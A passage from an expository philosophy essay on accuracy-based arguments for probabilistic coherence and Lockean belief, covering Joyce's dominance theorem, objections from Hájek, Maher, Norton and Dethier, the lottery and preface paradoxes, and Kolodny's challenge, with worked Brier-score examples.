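Predd and colleagues extended both halves to every continuous, strictly proper score, provided that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each proposition. They replaced squared distance with a *Bregman divergence*. Here, the divergence of $x$ from $y$ is the extra penalty that someone with credence $y$ expects if she states $x$ instead. For the Brier score this is $(x - y)^2$. Other scores have different divergences, but they all satisfy the inequality that the proof needs. The guaranteed gain is at least the divergence between the incoherent credences and the nearest coherent ones, with "nearest" measured by the same divergence.

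The logarithmic score is a common example. Its penalty for each proposition is minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to the proposition's actual truth value, so certainty in a falsehood has an infinite penalty. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an average penalty of about 0.714 in both worlds, compared with about 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.5. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses divergences of this kind, including the logarithmic one, to measure how incoherent a set of credences is.

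Later work removed the assumption that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each proposition. Pruss reports in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that Pettigrew announced this result with a flawed proof, and that Nielsen and Pruss then found correct proofs. *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) concludes that the argument for coherence can now start from much weaker conditions. But all of this work still assumes strict propriety or something close to it.

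### From the theorem to a rule about credences

A theorem about distances doesn't tell anyone what to believe. Pettigrew, whose 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* develops the argument at length, says that it has three ingredients: an account of which measures of inaccuracy are legitimate, a principle about rational choice, and a theorem that connects them. Put together, they give this argument:

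1. The aim in having credences is to be accurate.
2. The Brier score, or some other strictly proper score, measures inaccuracy.
3. It is irrational to have credences if others are certain to serve that aim better.
4. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are certain to be more accurate.
5. So it is irrational to have incoherent credences.

On this argument, coherence is worth having only because incoherence reduces accuracy, so Kolodny's complaint about "psychic tidiness" doesn't apply. Unlike Kolodny's example of the consistent believer in absurdities, the argument also compares a person's credences with others she could have had in the same world.

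The third premise needs care. In *Arguments For - Or Against - Probabilism?*, Alan Hájek found the same structure in four arguments for coherence, including Joyce's and the Dutch book argument. According to Pettigrew, Hájek objects that the first half of Joyce's theorem establishes nothing on its own. If breaking a rule leads to something bad, that is a reason to keep the rule only if keeping it prevents the bad thing. Perhaps other credences dominate the coherent ones too.

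A game that Pettigrew calls Name Your Fortune shows a problem with treating every dominated option as irrational. A player names any whole number and receives that much. Whatever number she names, a higher one would have been better, but it seems harsh to call her irrational for not naming the best number when there isn't one. Joyce accepts that verdict. Pettigrew prefers a weaker principle, which condemns an option only if it is dominated by an alternative that is not itself dominated.

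The second half of the theorem satisfies this weaker principle. The set of credences that dominates the incoherent set is coherent, so no other set dominates it. Hájek was right about the 1998 argument, which proved only the first half, but anyone who accepts a strictly proper score can now fully answer his objection.

### Which measures of accuracy?

The philosopher Patrick Maher objected to an earlier step. He argued in 2002 that Joyce had given poor reasons for his last two conditions, and that plain distance between credence and truth-value is a natural measure of inaccuracy that Joyce was not justified in excluding. If plain distance is allowed, the theorem fails. For example, the incoherent credences 0.6 and 0.6 have an average error of 0.5 in both worlds, the same as the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5.

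Joyce's defense of Weak Convexity is weaker than he needs. "Extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue", he writes, and he imagines someone who raises her confidence in two propositions, becomes less accurate, then raises it again by the same amounts and regains her original accuracy. That would be absurd, but it can't happen if inaccuracy is measured by plain distance. Suppose that p is true. Credences of 0.6 in p and 0 in not-p have a total error of 0.4, and so do credences of 1 and 0.4. The halfway point, 0.8 and 0.2, also has a total error of 0.4, and Joyce's absurdity arises only if its error is larger than that of the other two.

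A better reply to Maher is that plain distance can favor credences that few people would call accurate. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and nobody has any idea which. A credence of one third in each cup seems exactly right, and its average error by plain distance is 4/9 wherever the ball is. Someone who gives zero to all three cups has an average error of only 1/3 wherever it is. Plain distance therefore favors being certain that each cup is empty, even while knowing that the ball is under one of them.

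Joyce based the second version of his argument, "Accuracy and Coherence" (2009), on this kind of reply. He dropped Weak Convexity and Symmetry, and instead required that no other credences dominate coherent ones on any acceptable measure of accuracy. He reasoned that any coherent credences could be the right ones for somebody, such as a person who knows that the objective chances match them, so a good measure would not rule them out before any evidence came in.

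This still leaves many measures, and the philosopher Aaron Bronfman pointed out that they can disagree about which credences dominate a given incoherent set. Pettigrew gives the example of Phil, who has a credence of 0.9 in X and 0.2 in not-X. On the logarithmic score, the coherent credences that dominate Phil's assign X a value between about 0.849 and 0.859. On another strictly proper score, the spherical score, they assign X a value between about 0.839 and 0.848. The ranges don't overlap. If Phil doesn't know which score measures accuracy, or if neither measures it better than the other, he can't point to any credences that are certainly more accurate than his own.

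Pettigrew responds by allowing only the Brier score. He argues that the distance from one set of credences to another should equal the distance back, and squared distance is the only candidate that meets this condition. Joyce thinks this response is unnecessary, since Phil can know that he has gone wrong on every legitimate measure without knowing which credences he should have had. But if no single score is the right one, "more accurate" seems to mean more accurate on all of them, and in that sense no other credences dominate Phil's. Pettigrew avoids this problem by allowing only one score, but he then has more to defend.

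### Does strict propriety assume the conclusion?

In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, the philosopher of science John Norton objects that the theorem depends on the exact form of the score. If the exponent in the Brier score changes from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99, the proof fails. The rain example doesn't show this, because 0.5 and 0.5 still scores better than 0.6 and 0.6 if the errors are cubed, but the three-cup example does. The table gives the credence that, when assigned equally to all three cups, has the lowest score wherever the ball is.

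| Exponent | Best equal credence in each cup | Total for the three cups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.99 | 0.332 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 2.01 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 1.243 |

For every exponent in the table except 2, an incoherent set of credences dominates one third in each. Norton concludes that closeness to the truth alone gives almost no support to the claim that credences should be probabilities. In his view, people who choose the exponent 2, or any other strictly proper score, tacitly assume that claim.

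The table also shows the natural answer, which is that it would be strange if accuracy required credences of 0.414 in each of three cups when the ball is under exactly one. This is a reason to reject the exponent 3, and it assumes only that one third in each is sometimes right, not that all incoherent credences are wrong. The argument then takes a substantive step from the premise that coherent credences are sometimes right to the conclusion that incoherent ones never are. Norton also says that the premises of any such proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion, but this is true of every valid argument. It is a problem only if nobody could accept the premises before accepting the conclusion.

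Pruss argues that an opponent of coherence would not. Strict propriety ensures that coherent people never have reason to change their credences without new evidence. Someone who thinks that certain incoherent credences are also rational will want the same protection for those. But if an incoherent person's own credences must come out best by her lights, then she can't also prefer credences that are certain to be more accurate. So the following four claims can't all be true:

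1. People should prefer what is certain to be better.
2. Some incoherent credences are rational.
3. Rational credences never rank other credences as more accurate than themselves.
4. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is certain to be more accurate.

Supporters of coherence give up the second claim, and their opponents can give up the fourth by rejecting the scores that imply it.

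The opponent needs a way to work out expectations from incoherent credences, and Pruss offers one that works for many of them. It starts with the lowest amount an option can pay, then adds each step up to the next possible amount, multiplied by the credence in getting at least the higher amount. By this method, the woman with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain values a one-dollar ticket on either at $0.60. She values the two together at $1, because together they always pay $1. Once she holds one ticket, the other is worth only $0.40 to her, so the bookmaker can't sell her both for $1.20. The method works only for people who are never more confident of a claim than of something that claim implies. This excludes the man with the umbrella, who gives 0.5 to dry weather with May in office but only 0.1 to dry weather.

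Pruss also proves that on some measures of accuracy, people like this woman never expect to do better by changing their credences. He concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for coherence, but not very much. That seems a fair assessment of how much they should sway a determined opponent. But that opponent has to deny that the Brier score measures accuracy, even in a case as plain as credences of 0.6 and 0.6 against 0.5 and 0.5. For someone who finds squared error a sensible measure on other grounds, as many forecasters do, the theorem is as strong an argument for coherence as before.

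### Which worlds count?

So far, "in every possible world" has meant in every world that classical logic allows. Dethier's *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic* shows how heavily the dominance argument depends on this restriction. Suppose we add an impossible world, at the point (1, 1), in which it both rains and doesn't rain. In that world the credences 0.6 and 0.6 have a Brier score of 0.16, lower than the 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. Since 0.6 and 0.6 is now a weighted average of the three worlds' points, the second half of the proof implies that nothing dominates it any longer. Other logics allow other sets of worlds, and Williams proved in 2012 that each set has its own class of undominated credences.

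So the argument can't persuade someone to accept classical logic. Dethier thinks we can't dismiss this problem by replying that nobody will ever be in a world where it both rains and doesn't. Most philosophers think water is H₂O in every world that is really possible. If impossible worlds don't count, then anyone with less than full confidence that water is H₂O has dominated credences. Every chemist before the discovery would then be irrational, however well she followed her evidence.

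Dethier solves this by appealing to evidence. Chemists needed evidence to find out what water is, but nobody needs any to rule out a contradiction, and this difference can justify leaving out only the contradictory worlds. The argument for coherence then still works, but it no longer rests on accuracy alone. In 2021, Pettigrew instead defined the relevant worlds as those a person has not yet ruled out. On that view, someone who hasn't noticed that one claim implies another may break the probability laws without being irrational. The proof still holds, since it works for any fixed set of worlds, but the coherence it supports is relative to that set.

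### When the evidence forbids the better credences

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a more direct difficulty about evidence in 2012, using a case like this one. A woman knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Her credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but her credence in tails is 0.7. She is incoherent, so other sets of credences dominate hers, but all of them change her credence in heads. If she kept it at 0.2, raising her credence in tails would make her less accurate if the coin landed heads, and lowering it would make her less accurate if the coin landed tails. Her evidence therefore rules out every set of credences that dominates her own, and it is unclear why she should be troubled by alternatives she isn't allowed to adopt.

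| Credences in heads and tails | Score if heads | Score if tails | Expected score, given the chance of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.565 | 0.065 | 0.165 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1625 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The second row is her projection, which scores better than her credences in both worlds. The third row is what her evidence supports. It has the best expected score of the three, but it doesn't dominate her credences because it scores worse than they do if the coin lands heads.

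Part of the answer is that the argument doesn't require her to adopt the second row. Both Joyce and Pettigrew deny that people with dominated credences should switch to the ones that dominate them. Dominance shows that something is wrong with her credences, but not which coherent credences she should have. Joyce says that if one set of credences dominates another, every consistent body of evidence supports the dominating set better. That fits the table, where the second row has a better expected score than the first even though the evidence favors the third over both.

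A critic can say that fitting the evidence is a separate aim, which might outweigh accuracy or limit its pursuit. In "Accuracy and Evidence" (2013), Pettigrew considered several ways it could be separate and conceded that each would undermine Joyce's argument. He therefore argued that it isn't separate, and that people should follow their evidence because doing so serves accuracy. His main example is the rule that credences should match known chances. He derives it from a second principle of choice, which rules out an option if some alternative is certain to have a better expected outcome, calculated from the chances. In the coin case, this principle rules out the first two rows.

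The derivation depends on caring about what the chances favor, and Pettigrew admits that he has no answer for someone who asks why she should. It also covers only evidence about chances. If accuracy can't explain some other demand of evidence, his reply to the critic is incomplete, and the woman with the coin could again say that no permissible credences are certain to be more accurate than hers.

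## When accuracy favours inconsistent full beliefs

Joyce's theorem is about credences. There is also an accuracy argument for full beliefs, but it excludes less. It rules out every direct contradiction but only some larger inconsistent sets. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, who raised the coin objection to Joyce, proposed this weaker standard in *Accuracy, Coherence and Evidence* (2015): people's beliefs need not be consistent, as long as no other set of beliefs dominates them. Easwaran, in *Dr. Truthlove* (2016), and Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019), later asked what someone would believe if she cared only about believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. They found that she would sometimes have beliefs that can't all be true.

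### Scoring four attitudes

The argument uses the points score, with R for a true belief and −W for a false one. Someone considering whether p is true has four options:

| Attitude | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Believe p only | R | −W |
| Believe not-p only (disbelieve p) | −W | R |
| Believe neither | 0 | 0 |
| Believe both | R − W | R − W |

If W is greater than R, the last row is negative in both columns, so believing neither p nor its negation dominates believing both. With R = 1 and W = 1.5, a person who believes both loses half a point whether or not p is true.

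W must be strictly greater than R. If they are equal, believing both scores zero in both worlds, as does believing neither, and nothing dominates it. Daoust assumes only that W is at least as large as R and concludes that a contradiction always scores below zero, which doesn't follow if the two are equal.

Under this score, tossing a coin to decide which of two contradictory beliefs to drop has an expected gain of (W − R)/2, because dropping the false belief gains W and dropping the true one loses R. The expected gain was zero when accuracy was measured by the proportion of true beliefs. Dropping both beliefs is better still, since it gains W − R for certain.

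### How probable must a belief be?

Suppose that p has probability $q$ on a person's evidence. If she believes it, her expected score is $qR - (1-q)W$. If she suspends judgment, it is zero. Believing is therefore better when

$$q > \frac{W}{R+W}$$

The threshold is 0.6 if W = 1.5R, two-thirds if W = 2R, and 0.9 if W = 9R. A person who minds being wrong more therefore needs more evidence before she believes a claim.

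Since the total score is a sum, she can apply this test to each proposition separately. The set of beliefs with the highest expected score contains every proposition above the threshold and none below it. At the threshold, believing and suspending are equally good. The *Lockean thesis* is the idea that people should believe whatever they are sufficiently confident of, and this result derives it from accuracy. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, calls the result the Easwaran–Dorst theorem, though Dorst says that Easwaran proved it first.

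No other set of beliefs dominates one chosen in this way. If another set scored higher in every world, its expected score would also be higher, whatever probabilities the worlds had, but the chosen set already has the highest expected score. Steinberger (2018), in *Accuracy and epistemic conservatism*, adds that if every world has positive probability, no other set can tie with the chosen set in some worlds and beat it in the rest. The proof works whether or not the chosen beliefs are consistent.

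The man with three inconsistent beliefs about the day of his appointment, each two-thirds likely, scores 2R − W whichever day it is, because two of the beliefs are true and one is false. If W is greater than 2R, his score is negative, and he would certainly do better to believe none of them. If W is less than 2R, all three beliefs are above the threshold and nothing dominates them. More generally, an inconsistent set of $n$ beliefs can contain at most $n-1$ truths, so believing nothing dominates it if W is greater than $(n-1)R$. This argument requires W to be greater than R for a contradictory pair, and greater than 99R for a hundred beliefs that are only jointly inconsistent.

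Daniel Rothschild connected these results to betting in 2021. As Rooyakkers describes his setup, someone who believes p will buy a ticket worth $1 if p is true, at a price equal to the threshold, and someone who doesn't believe p will sell one at that price. With a threshold of 0.6, a woman who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is certain to lose 20 cents, just like the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6. Rothschild proved that a bookmaker can make such a bettor lose for certain exactly when her beliefs fit no coherent credences. Beliefs fit a set of credences if it puts everything she believes at or above the threshold and everything else at or below it. He also proved that these bettors are exactly those whose beliefs another set dominates on some additive score with the same threshold, if scores may weight propositions differently.

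So coherence still matters even where consistency fails. Easwaran and Dorst draw opposite conclusions from this about what beliefs are. According to Dorst, Easwaran wants to reduce talk of credences to talk of full beliefs, whereas Dorst thinks that believing something is just being confident enough of it.

### A three-ticket lottery

Suppose a lottery has three tickets, each equally likely to win, and exactly one winner. If R = 1 and W = 1.5, the threshold is 0.6. Each ticket has a two-thirds probability of losing. A person who wants the highest expected score will therefore believe four things that can't all be true: that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, that ticket 3 will lose, and that one of them will win.

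Three of her four beliefs are true however the draw turns out, so she always scores 3R − W, or 1.5. The table compares this with what she would score if she gave up some of her beliefs.

| Beliefs held | Score if ticket 1 wins | Score if ticket 2 wins | Score if ticket 3 wins | Expected score | Expected proportion true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3/4 |
| All except "ticket 1 will lose" | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 7/9 |
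| All except "one ticket will win" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Only "one ticket will win" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If she drops "ticket 1 will lose", her other beliefs are consistent. She gains W if ticket 1 wins, because she has dropped her only false belief, but loses R if either of the other tickets wins. On average she loses R/6. Dropping "one ticket will win" is worse, because she then loses R for certain.

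The second row isn't dominated either, because it scores highest if ticket 1 wins. Dominance alone therefore allows both the inconsistent set and the consistent one, so the case for keeping all four beliefs rests on their higher expected score.

The first two rows rank the other way round on the proportion of true beliefs. Dropping "ticket 1 will lose" raises the expected proportion from 3/4 to 7/9, because the belief's probability of two-thirds is below the average for the set. But two-thirds is above the threshold of 0.6, so dropping the belief lowers the expected score on the other measure. Neither measure rewards consistency as such. The proportion is highest in the last row, where she believes only what is certain.

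A larger penalty for errors would prevent the inconsistency in small lotteries, but for any finite penalty, a large enough lottery would bring it back. If W = 99R, the threshold is 0.99, and she should suspend judgment about the three tickets. But in a lottery with 1,000 tickets, each has a 99.9% chance of losing, so she should again believe of every ticket that it will lose.

### The preface paradox

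In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson found the same conflict outside lotteries, in ordinary scholarship. An author has checked and believes every claim in her book, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet her beliefs are inconsistent. Easwaran's Dr. Truthlove is such an author. She loves believing truths, hates believing falsehoods, has researched her book extensively, and knows the history of other books on the subject.

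Suppose that her book makes 1,000 claims, each 99% likely to be true, and that they are independent of each other. She should expect about ten errors. The probability that there are none is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. With W = 9R, the threshold is 0.9, so she should believe all 1,000 claims and also that at least one of them is false. Her expected score is about 901R.

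She could become consistent by giving up one claim, which would lower her expected score by only 0.9R. But she has no reason to pick any particular claim, and her remaining beliefs, that the other 999 claims are true and that the book contains an error, would together imply that the claim she gave up is false, even though it is 99% likely to be true. (Similarly, in the lottery, anyone who drops only the belief "ticket 1 will lose" has beliefs that together imply that ticket 1 will win.) She could instead give up the belief that the book contains an error, but she has better evidence for that than for any claim in the book. Suspending judgment on all 1,000 claims would be less arbitrary but would lower her expected score by about 900R.

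### Must beliefs be consistent after all?

Many philosophers would object however beliefs are scored, because they think nobody should believe that a lottery ticket will lose, only that it will probably lose. Dorst collects their reasons, including that believing something means ruling out its negation, that belief requires more than statistical evidence, and that people rely on their beliefs as premises when they reason.

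The last of these reasons matters in practice. Suppose the woman owns all three tickets. She believes ticket 1 will lose, so she throws it away. She reasons the same way about tickets 2 and 3, and so throws away a guaranteed prize. If people are to reason from all their beliefs together, inconsistent beliefs are dangerous, even when they score well for accuracy.

Dorst accepts that people need an attitude they can safely reason from in this way, but says that this attitude is being sure rather than believing. If someone is certain of several things, meaning that she gives each a credence of 1, those things are consistent with each other. He argues that belief, as people ordinarily use the word, is weaker than certainty. People who hear that there is a 70% chance of rain say they think it will rain, and it sounds odd to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is."

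This is partly a disagreement about what "belief" means, but the preface paradox is still a problem for the strict view. If belief requires being sure, Dr. Truthlove believes none of the claims in her book. If it requires more than statistical evidence, that rules out the lottery beliefs, but she has researched each of her claims, so she can keep believing them all and her beliefs remain inconsistent. Those who want belief to be consistent need some further condition to exclude her case. Dorst says that earlier theorists who also asked what to believe given one's epistemic aims, such as Isaac Levi, missed the Lockean result only because they required beliefs to include all their logical consequences. He points out that accuracy doesn't support that requirement. The demand for consistency may be right, but it has to be justified by what people use beliefs for.

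Dorst's own view, that R and W vary with the proposition and with the question someone has asked, has a drawback too. Suppose that Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people have one each. If someone asks who will win, it is natural to say "I think Steve will", although he will probably lose. Dorst explains this by saying that the question makes a wrong answer about the winner count for less. If R is 1 and the question lowers W from 2 to 0.923, the threshold for believing that Steve will win falls from two-thirds to just under 0.48. To rule out contradictory beliefs, Dorst requires that R for a true belief in any claim always be smaller than W for a false belief in its negation. He considers the worry that thresholds this flexible could be chosen to justify almost any set of beliefs. He replies that the context limits how they can vary, but the more they vary, the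 fewer large inconsistent sets the argument can exclude.

### Why should errors cost more than truths are worth?

Even the case against direct contradictions depends on W being greater than R. Suppose R = 3 and W = 2, and someone is about to toss a fair coin. A person who believes both that it will land heads and that it will land tails is certain to score one point. Suspending judgment scores nothing, so believing both dominates it.

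Dorst thinks the coin itself shows what is wrong with such values. Clearly nobody should believe both, and believing both is less accurate than believing neither, so errors must count for more. Steinberger finds this circular. Nobody can call suspending judgment more accurate until R and W have been chosen, so its accuracy can't be a reason for the choice. He agrees that caution is sensible, but doubts that anyone who values only accuracy can justify it.

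He considers two ways of trying. One is to point out that a person who believes a contradiction is certain to have a false belief, so in each world some other set of beliefs would be better. But which set is better depends on the world, and the same complaint would apply to the lottery, because whichever ticket wins, the woman would have done better without one of her beliefs. Defenders of the accuracy argument accept her beliefs, so they can't use this complaint against contradictions.

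The other way is to appeal to evidence, since nobody has good evidence that the coin will land heads. Steinberger grants, for the sake of argument, that concern for accuracy could explain why credences should match known chances. That would fix the credence in heads at 0.5, but not the values of R and W. If R = 3 and W = 2, a credence of 0.5 is enough for believing both that the coin will land heads and that it will land tails.

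Easwaran's cleverer defense is that W > R is only a convention about which attitude to call "belief". Suppose that someone "believes" whatever is more than 40% likely. She then fails to "believe" not-p only when p is at least 60% likely. Not "believing" not-p is therefore a cautious attitude towards p, and we can call that attitude belief instead. She then believes neither heads nor tails. Steinberger rejects this defense as well. It seems to work only if nothing makes an attitude a belief except how we score it. If believing something means taking it to be true, we can still ask whether someone may take both heads and tails to be true, and renaming her attitudes doesn't answer that. Hewson (2020) argues in *Accuracy Monism and Doxastic Dominance* that those who value only accuracy can avoid Steinberger's charge by slightly changing the definition of dominance.

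If no such repair works, Steinberger thinks they have two options. They can accept William James's view that the balance between R and W is a matter of temperament, in which case a bold enough person may believe a contradiction. Or they can admit that something besides accuracy matters. Steinberger reads Easwaran and Fitelson as already admitting this, because they value evidential support as well as truth. They can then say that nobody should believe a fair coin will land heads, because the evidence doesn't support it. But that objection applies to each half of the contradiction separately, and Kolodny could make it too.

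## Whether the two arguments conflict

Kolodny and the defenders of dominance arguments agree that beliefs and credences should ultimately be judged by how well they match the truth. But Kolodny finds no reason to be consistent as such, while the dominance arguments count against all incoherent credences and, if errors are penalized heavily enough, all contradictory beliefs.

Daoust calls this puzzling and looks for a way both Joyce and Kolodny could be right. He first considers whether they mean different things by "ought". On this reading, Joyce only describes what the rules of rationality require, while Kolodny denies that anyone has a reason to follow them. Daoust rejects this reading because Joyce says that rational people strive to be accurate, which ties the rules to something worth having. He concludes that the two arguments support different claims.

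### Avoiding inconsistency and being consistent

Daoust thinks that dominance supports the claim that one ought not to be inconsistent, but not the claim that one ought to be consistent. He separates the two claims, although they look equivalent because anyone who isn't inconsistent is consistent.

He relies on the philosopher Justin Snedegar's account of reasons. On this account, an aim gives someone a reason against an option if any alternative would serve the aim better, but a reason for an option only if that option serves the aim best. For example, someone choosing a drink may have a conclusive reason not to drink gin, but this doesn't give her a reason to drink everything that isn't gin, such as petrol.

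The points score for full beliefs has the same structure. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 1.5. Believing both p and not-p then always scores −0.5, while believing neither scores 0. Believing neither therefore dominates believing both, which gives a person a reason not to believe both. But if p is false, believing only p scores −1.5, a full point worse than the contradiction. Accuracy gives her no reason to hold that belief, even though it is consistent.

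A defender of dominance could reply that all the consistent attitudes should count as one option. That leaves two options, so a conclusive reason against being inconsistent is a reason to be consistent. Daoust answers that this grouping hides Kolodny's complaint about consistent sets of beliefs that are entirely false or improbable. But he concedes that "a reason to be consistent" is ambiguous and that the reply works on some readings.

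This concession is larger than it looks, because the reply works on the ordinary reading. "You ought to drink something other than gin" can be good advice, and nobody would take it as a recommendation to drink petrol. Kolodny's question also fits this reading better. In the passage Daoust quotes, he asks what can be said for making one's attitudes coherent "as such", which doesn't sound like a question about each individual coherent set.

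Suppose a person knows only that a change will make her consistent or coherent. If she believes a contradiction, she can expect the change to raise her points score on average, as it does when someone tosses a coin to decide which belief to drop. If her credences are incoherent, the change may well make her less accurate. The woman who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has a Brier score of 0.26 whatever the weather. If she picked a coherent pair at random, with every credence in rain from 0 to 1 equally likely, her average score would be worse, about 0.33, whether or not it rained. Only pairs with a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 are certain to be more accurate than her current credences. To that extent, Kolodny is right that coherence as such does not improve her accuracy.

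Daoust considers a second reply: people ought to move to the option that dominates their own, and since that option is consistent, they ought to be consistent. He answers that this supports only some consistent sets of beliefs, as would a rule that people should believe only truths. Many philosophers want an obligation that covers every consistent set, including the false and unreasonable ones. He accepts that the reply succeeds for anyone who doesn't need the obligation to cover them all.

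The reply has a more serious problem. Only believing neither p nor not-p dominates believing both. If the evidence makes p 90% likely, believing p alone has an expected score of 0.75, while believing neither scores zero. A person who switched to believing neither would give up a well-supported belief for no good reason.

Joyce doesn't ask anyone to do this. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, quotes Joyce's comparison with the weather. Churchill, in northern Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok in every season, but pointing this out doesn't amount to recommending Churchill. Williams similarly holds that someone who knows that another set of credences dominates hers ought not to keep her own, but that there may be many such sets, and at most she is permitted to move to one of them. Following Hájek, he adds that some of these sets are themselves incoherent.

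Daoust is therefore right that dominance rules out keeping incoherent beliefs but doesn't determine which beliefs should replace them. This concedes less to Kolodny than it may seem, because anyone who cares about accuracy still has a reason to give up the incoherent beliefs.

### One statement in two wordings

An example supports both Kolodny and Joyce. A woman reads a statement in two wordings without noticing that they are equivalent, and gives one a credence of 0.6 and the other 0.3. Equivalent statements are true in the same worlds, so coherence requires the same credence in both. Her projection is the average, 0.45 for each wording.

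To compare this with the proportion of true beliefs, we can count an answer as right if it is above 0.5 when the statement is true or below 0.5 when it is false.

| Credences | Brier score if true | Brier score if false | Share right if true | Share right if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.3025 | 0.2025 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging improves her Brier score by 0.0225 whether the statement is true or false, as the theorem guarantees. But if the statement is true, averaging also leaves both of her answers on the wrong side of 0.5. The Brier score still improves because raising 0.3 to 0.45 cuts that answer's squared error from 0.49 to 0.3025, which outweighs the increase from 0.16 to 0.3025 for the other wording.

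She can't avoid this by choosing a different coherent credence. Only values between about 0.43 and 0.47 are more accurate than her original pair in both worlds, and all of them are below 0.5. Giving 0.6 to both wordings would make both answers right if the statement were true, but would raise her Brier score from 0.225 to 0.36 if it were false.

The share of right answers behaves just as it did for contradictory beliefs. If the statement has probability $q$ on her evidence, averaging changes the expected share by

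$$(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} - q$$

so she gains if the statement is probably false and loses if it is probably true. The theorem offers no protection here because the share isn't a strictly proper score. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects the same share of right answers whether she states 0.6 or 0.9.

Which measure matters depends on what the answers are for. An editor deciding whether to print a claim or cut it may care only whether her credence is above some threshold. An insurer setting a price cares how far his credence is from the truth, so the averaged credences are better for him in either world.

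### Who is compared with whom

Joyce's theorem compares an incoherent person's credences with their projection, which is certain to be more accurate. It does not show that coherent people are always more accurate than incoherent people, and they aren't. In the rain example, a man with coherent credences of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.81 on a dry day, while the woman with 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.26. His expected score is better than hers only if rain is more than about 69% likely. The theorem guarantees only that he does better than she does in at least one world, since no credences dominate coherent ones.

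Whether coherent people are more accurate on average is a question of fact. The geometry does show how much of the answer could come from incoherence itself. When the propositions are a statement and its negation, or one statement in two wordings, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Brier}(c, v) = \text{Brier}(c^*, v) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - c_i^*)^2$$

The last term is the penalty for incoherence, and the term before it is the score of the projection $c^*$. For the woman with the two wordings, these terms are 0.0225 and 0.3025 if the statement is true, so incoherence accounts for about 7% of her score. The rest comes from her credences being too low on average, which could also happen if they were coherent.

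So if slightly incoherent forecasters were much less accurate than coherent ones, their incoherence could not directly explain most of the difference. Their projections would have to be worse too, as Kolodny would expect if incoherence is a sign of neglected evidence.

*Accuracy and Coherence*, an article published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that accuracy and coherence often trade off in human thinking. Past a certain point, changing how people reason to make their judgments more accurate tends to make those judgments less coherent.

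For example, suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to p and 0.5 to not-p because she knows nothing about either. She is coherent and scores 0.25. She then researches the two separately, from different sources, and ends up with 0.8 and 0.3. Her research made her incoherent, but if p is in fact 75% likely, her expected score improved to 0.19. Moving to her projection of 0.75 and 0.25 would improve it only a little more, to 0.1875.

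### Becoming less incoherent

Almost nobody is fully coherent, so it matters whether becoming more coherent is worthwhile. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel address this question in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) and in later work. They measure how incoherent someone is by the distance from her credences to the nearest coherent ones. With the Brier score, this is the mean squared distance to her projection, and it equals the largest improvement in score that any other credences can guarantee her. For the woman with the two wordings, it is 0.0225.

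They found that being more accurate and being less incoherent are compatible aims but not equivalent ones, and that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One such way is to move in a straight line towards the projection. With the Brier score, someone who goes a fraction $\lambda$ of the way secures at least

$$\lambda(2 - \lambda)$$

of the gain that the whole journey would guarantee. Half the correction therefore brings three-quarters of the guaranteed gain. If the woman moves halfway, to 0.525 and 0.375, her score falls from 0.325 to about 0.308 if the statement is true, and from 0.225 to about 0.208 if it is false. One of her answers is still above 0.5 and the other below, so the share of right answers hasn't changed. It changes only when she is more than two-thirds of the way there.

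Other ways of becoming less incoherent don't guarantee greater accuracy. If the woman lowers 0.6 to 0.5 and leaves 0.3 alone, the gap between her answers shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, but her score worsens from 0.325 to 0.37 if the statement is true. A more coherent person can also be less accurate than a less coherent one. A man who gives the two wordings 0.9 and 0.8 is much less incoherent than she is, but if the statement is false, he scores 0.725, which is worse than her 0.225.

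The straight line to the projection may also be the wrong direction for someone who has evidence. Konek uses a variant of the coin example in which a man knows that the chance of heads is 0.2 but gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. He has to choose between two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff, given the chance of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Gamble G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

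He chooses G, the better gamble, if he decides by his credence in heads, and F if he decides by his credence in tails. Moving to his projection, 0.5 and 0.5, is certain to improve his Brier score, and no bookmaker can then make a Dutch book against him. But he now chooses F whichever credence he uses, so, as with the two wordings, he has lost the one credence that led to the better choice.

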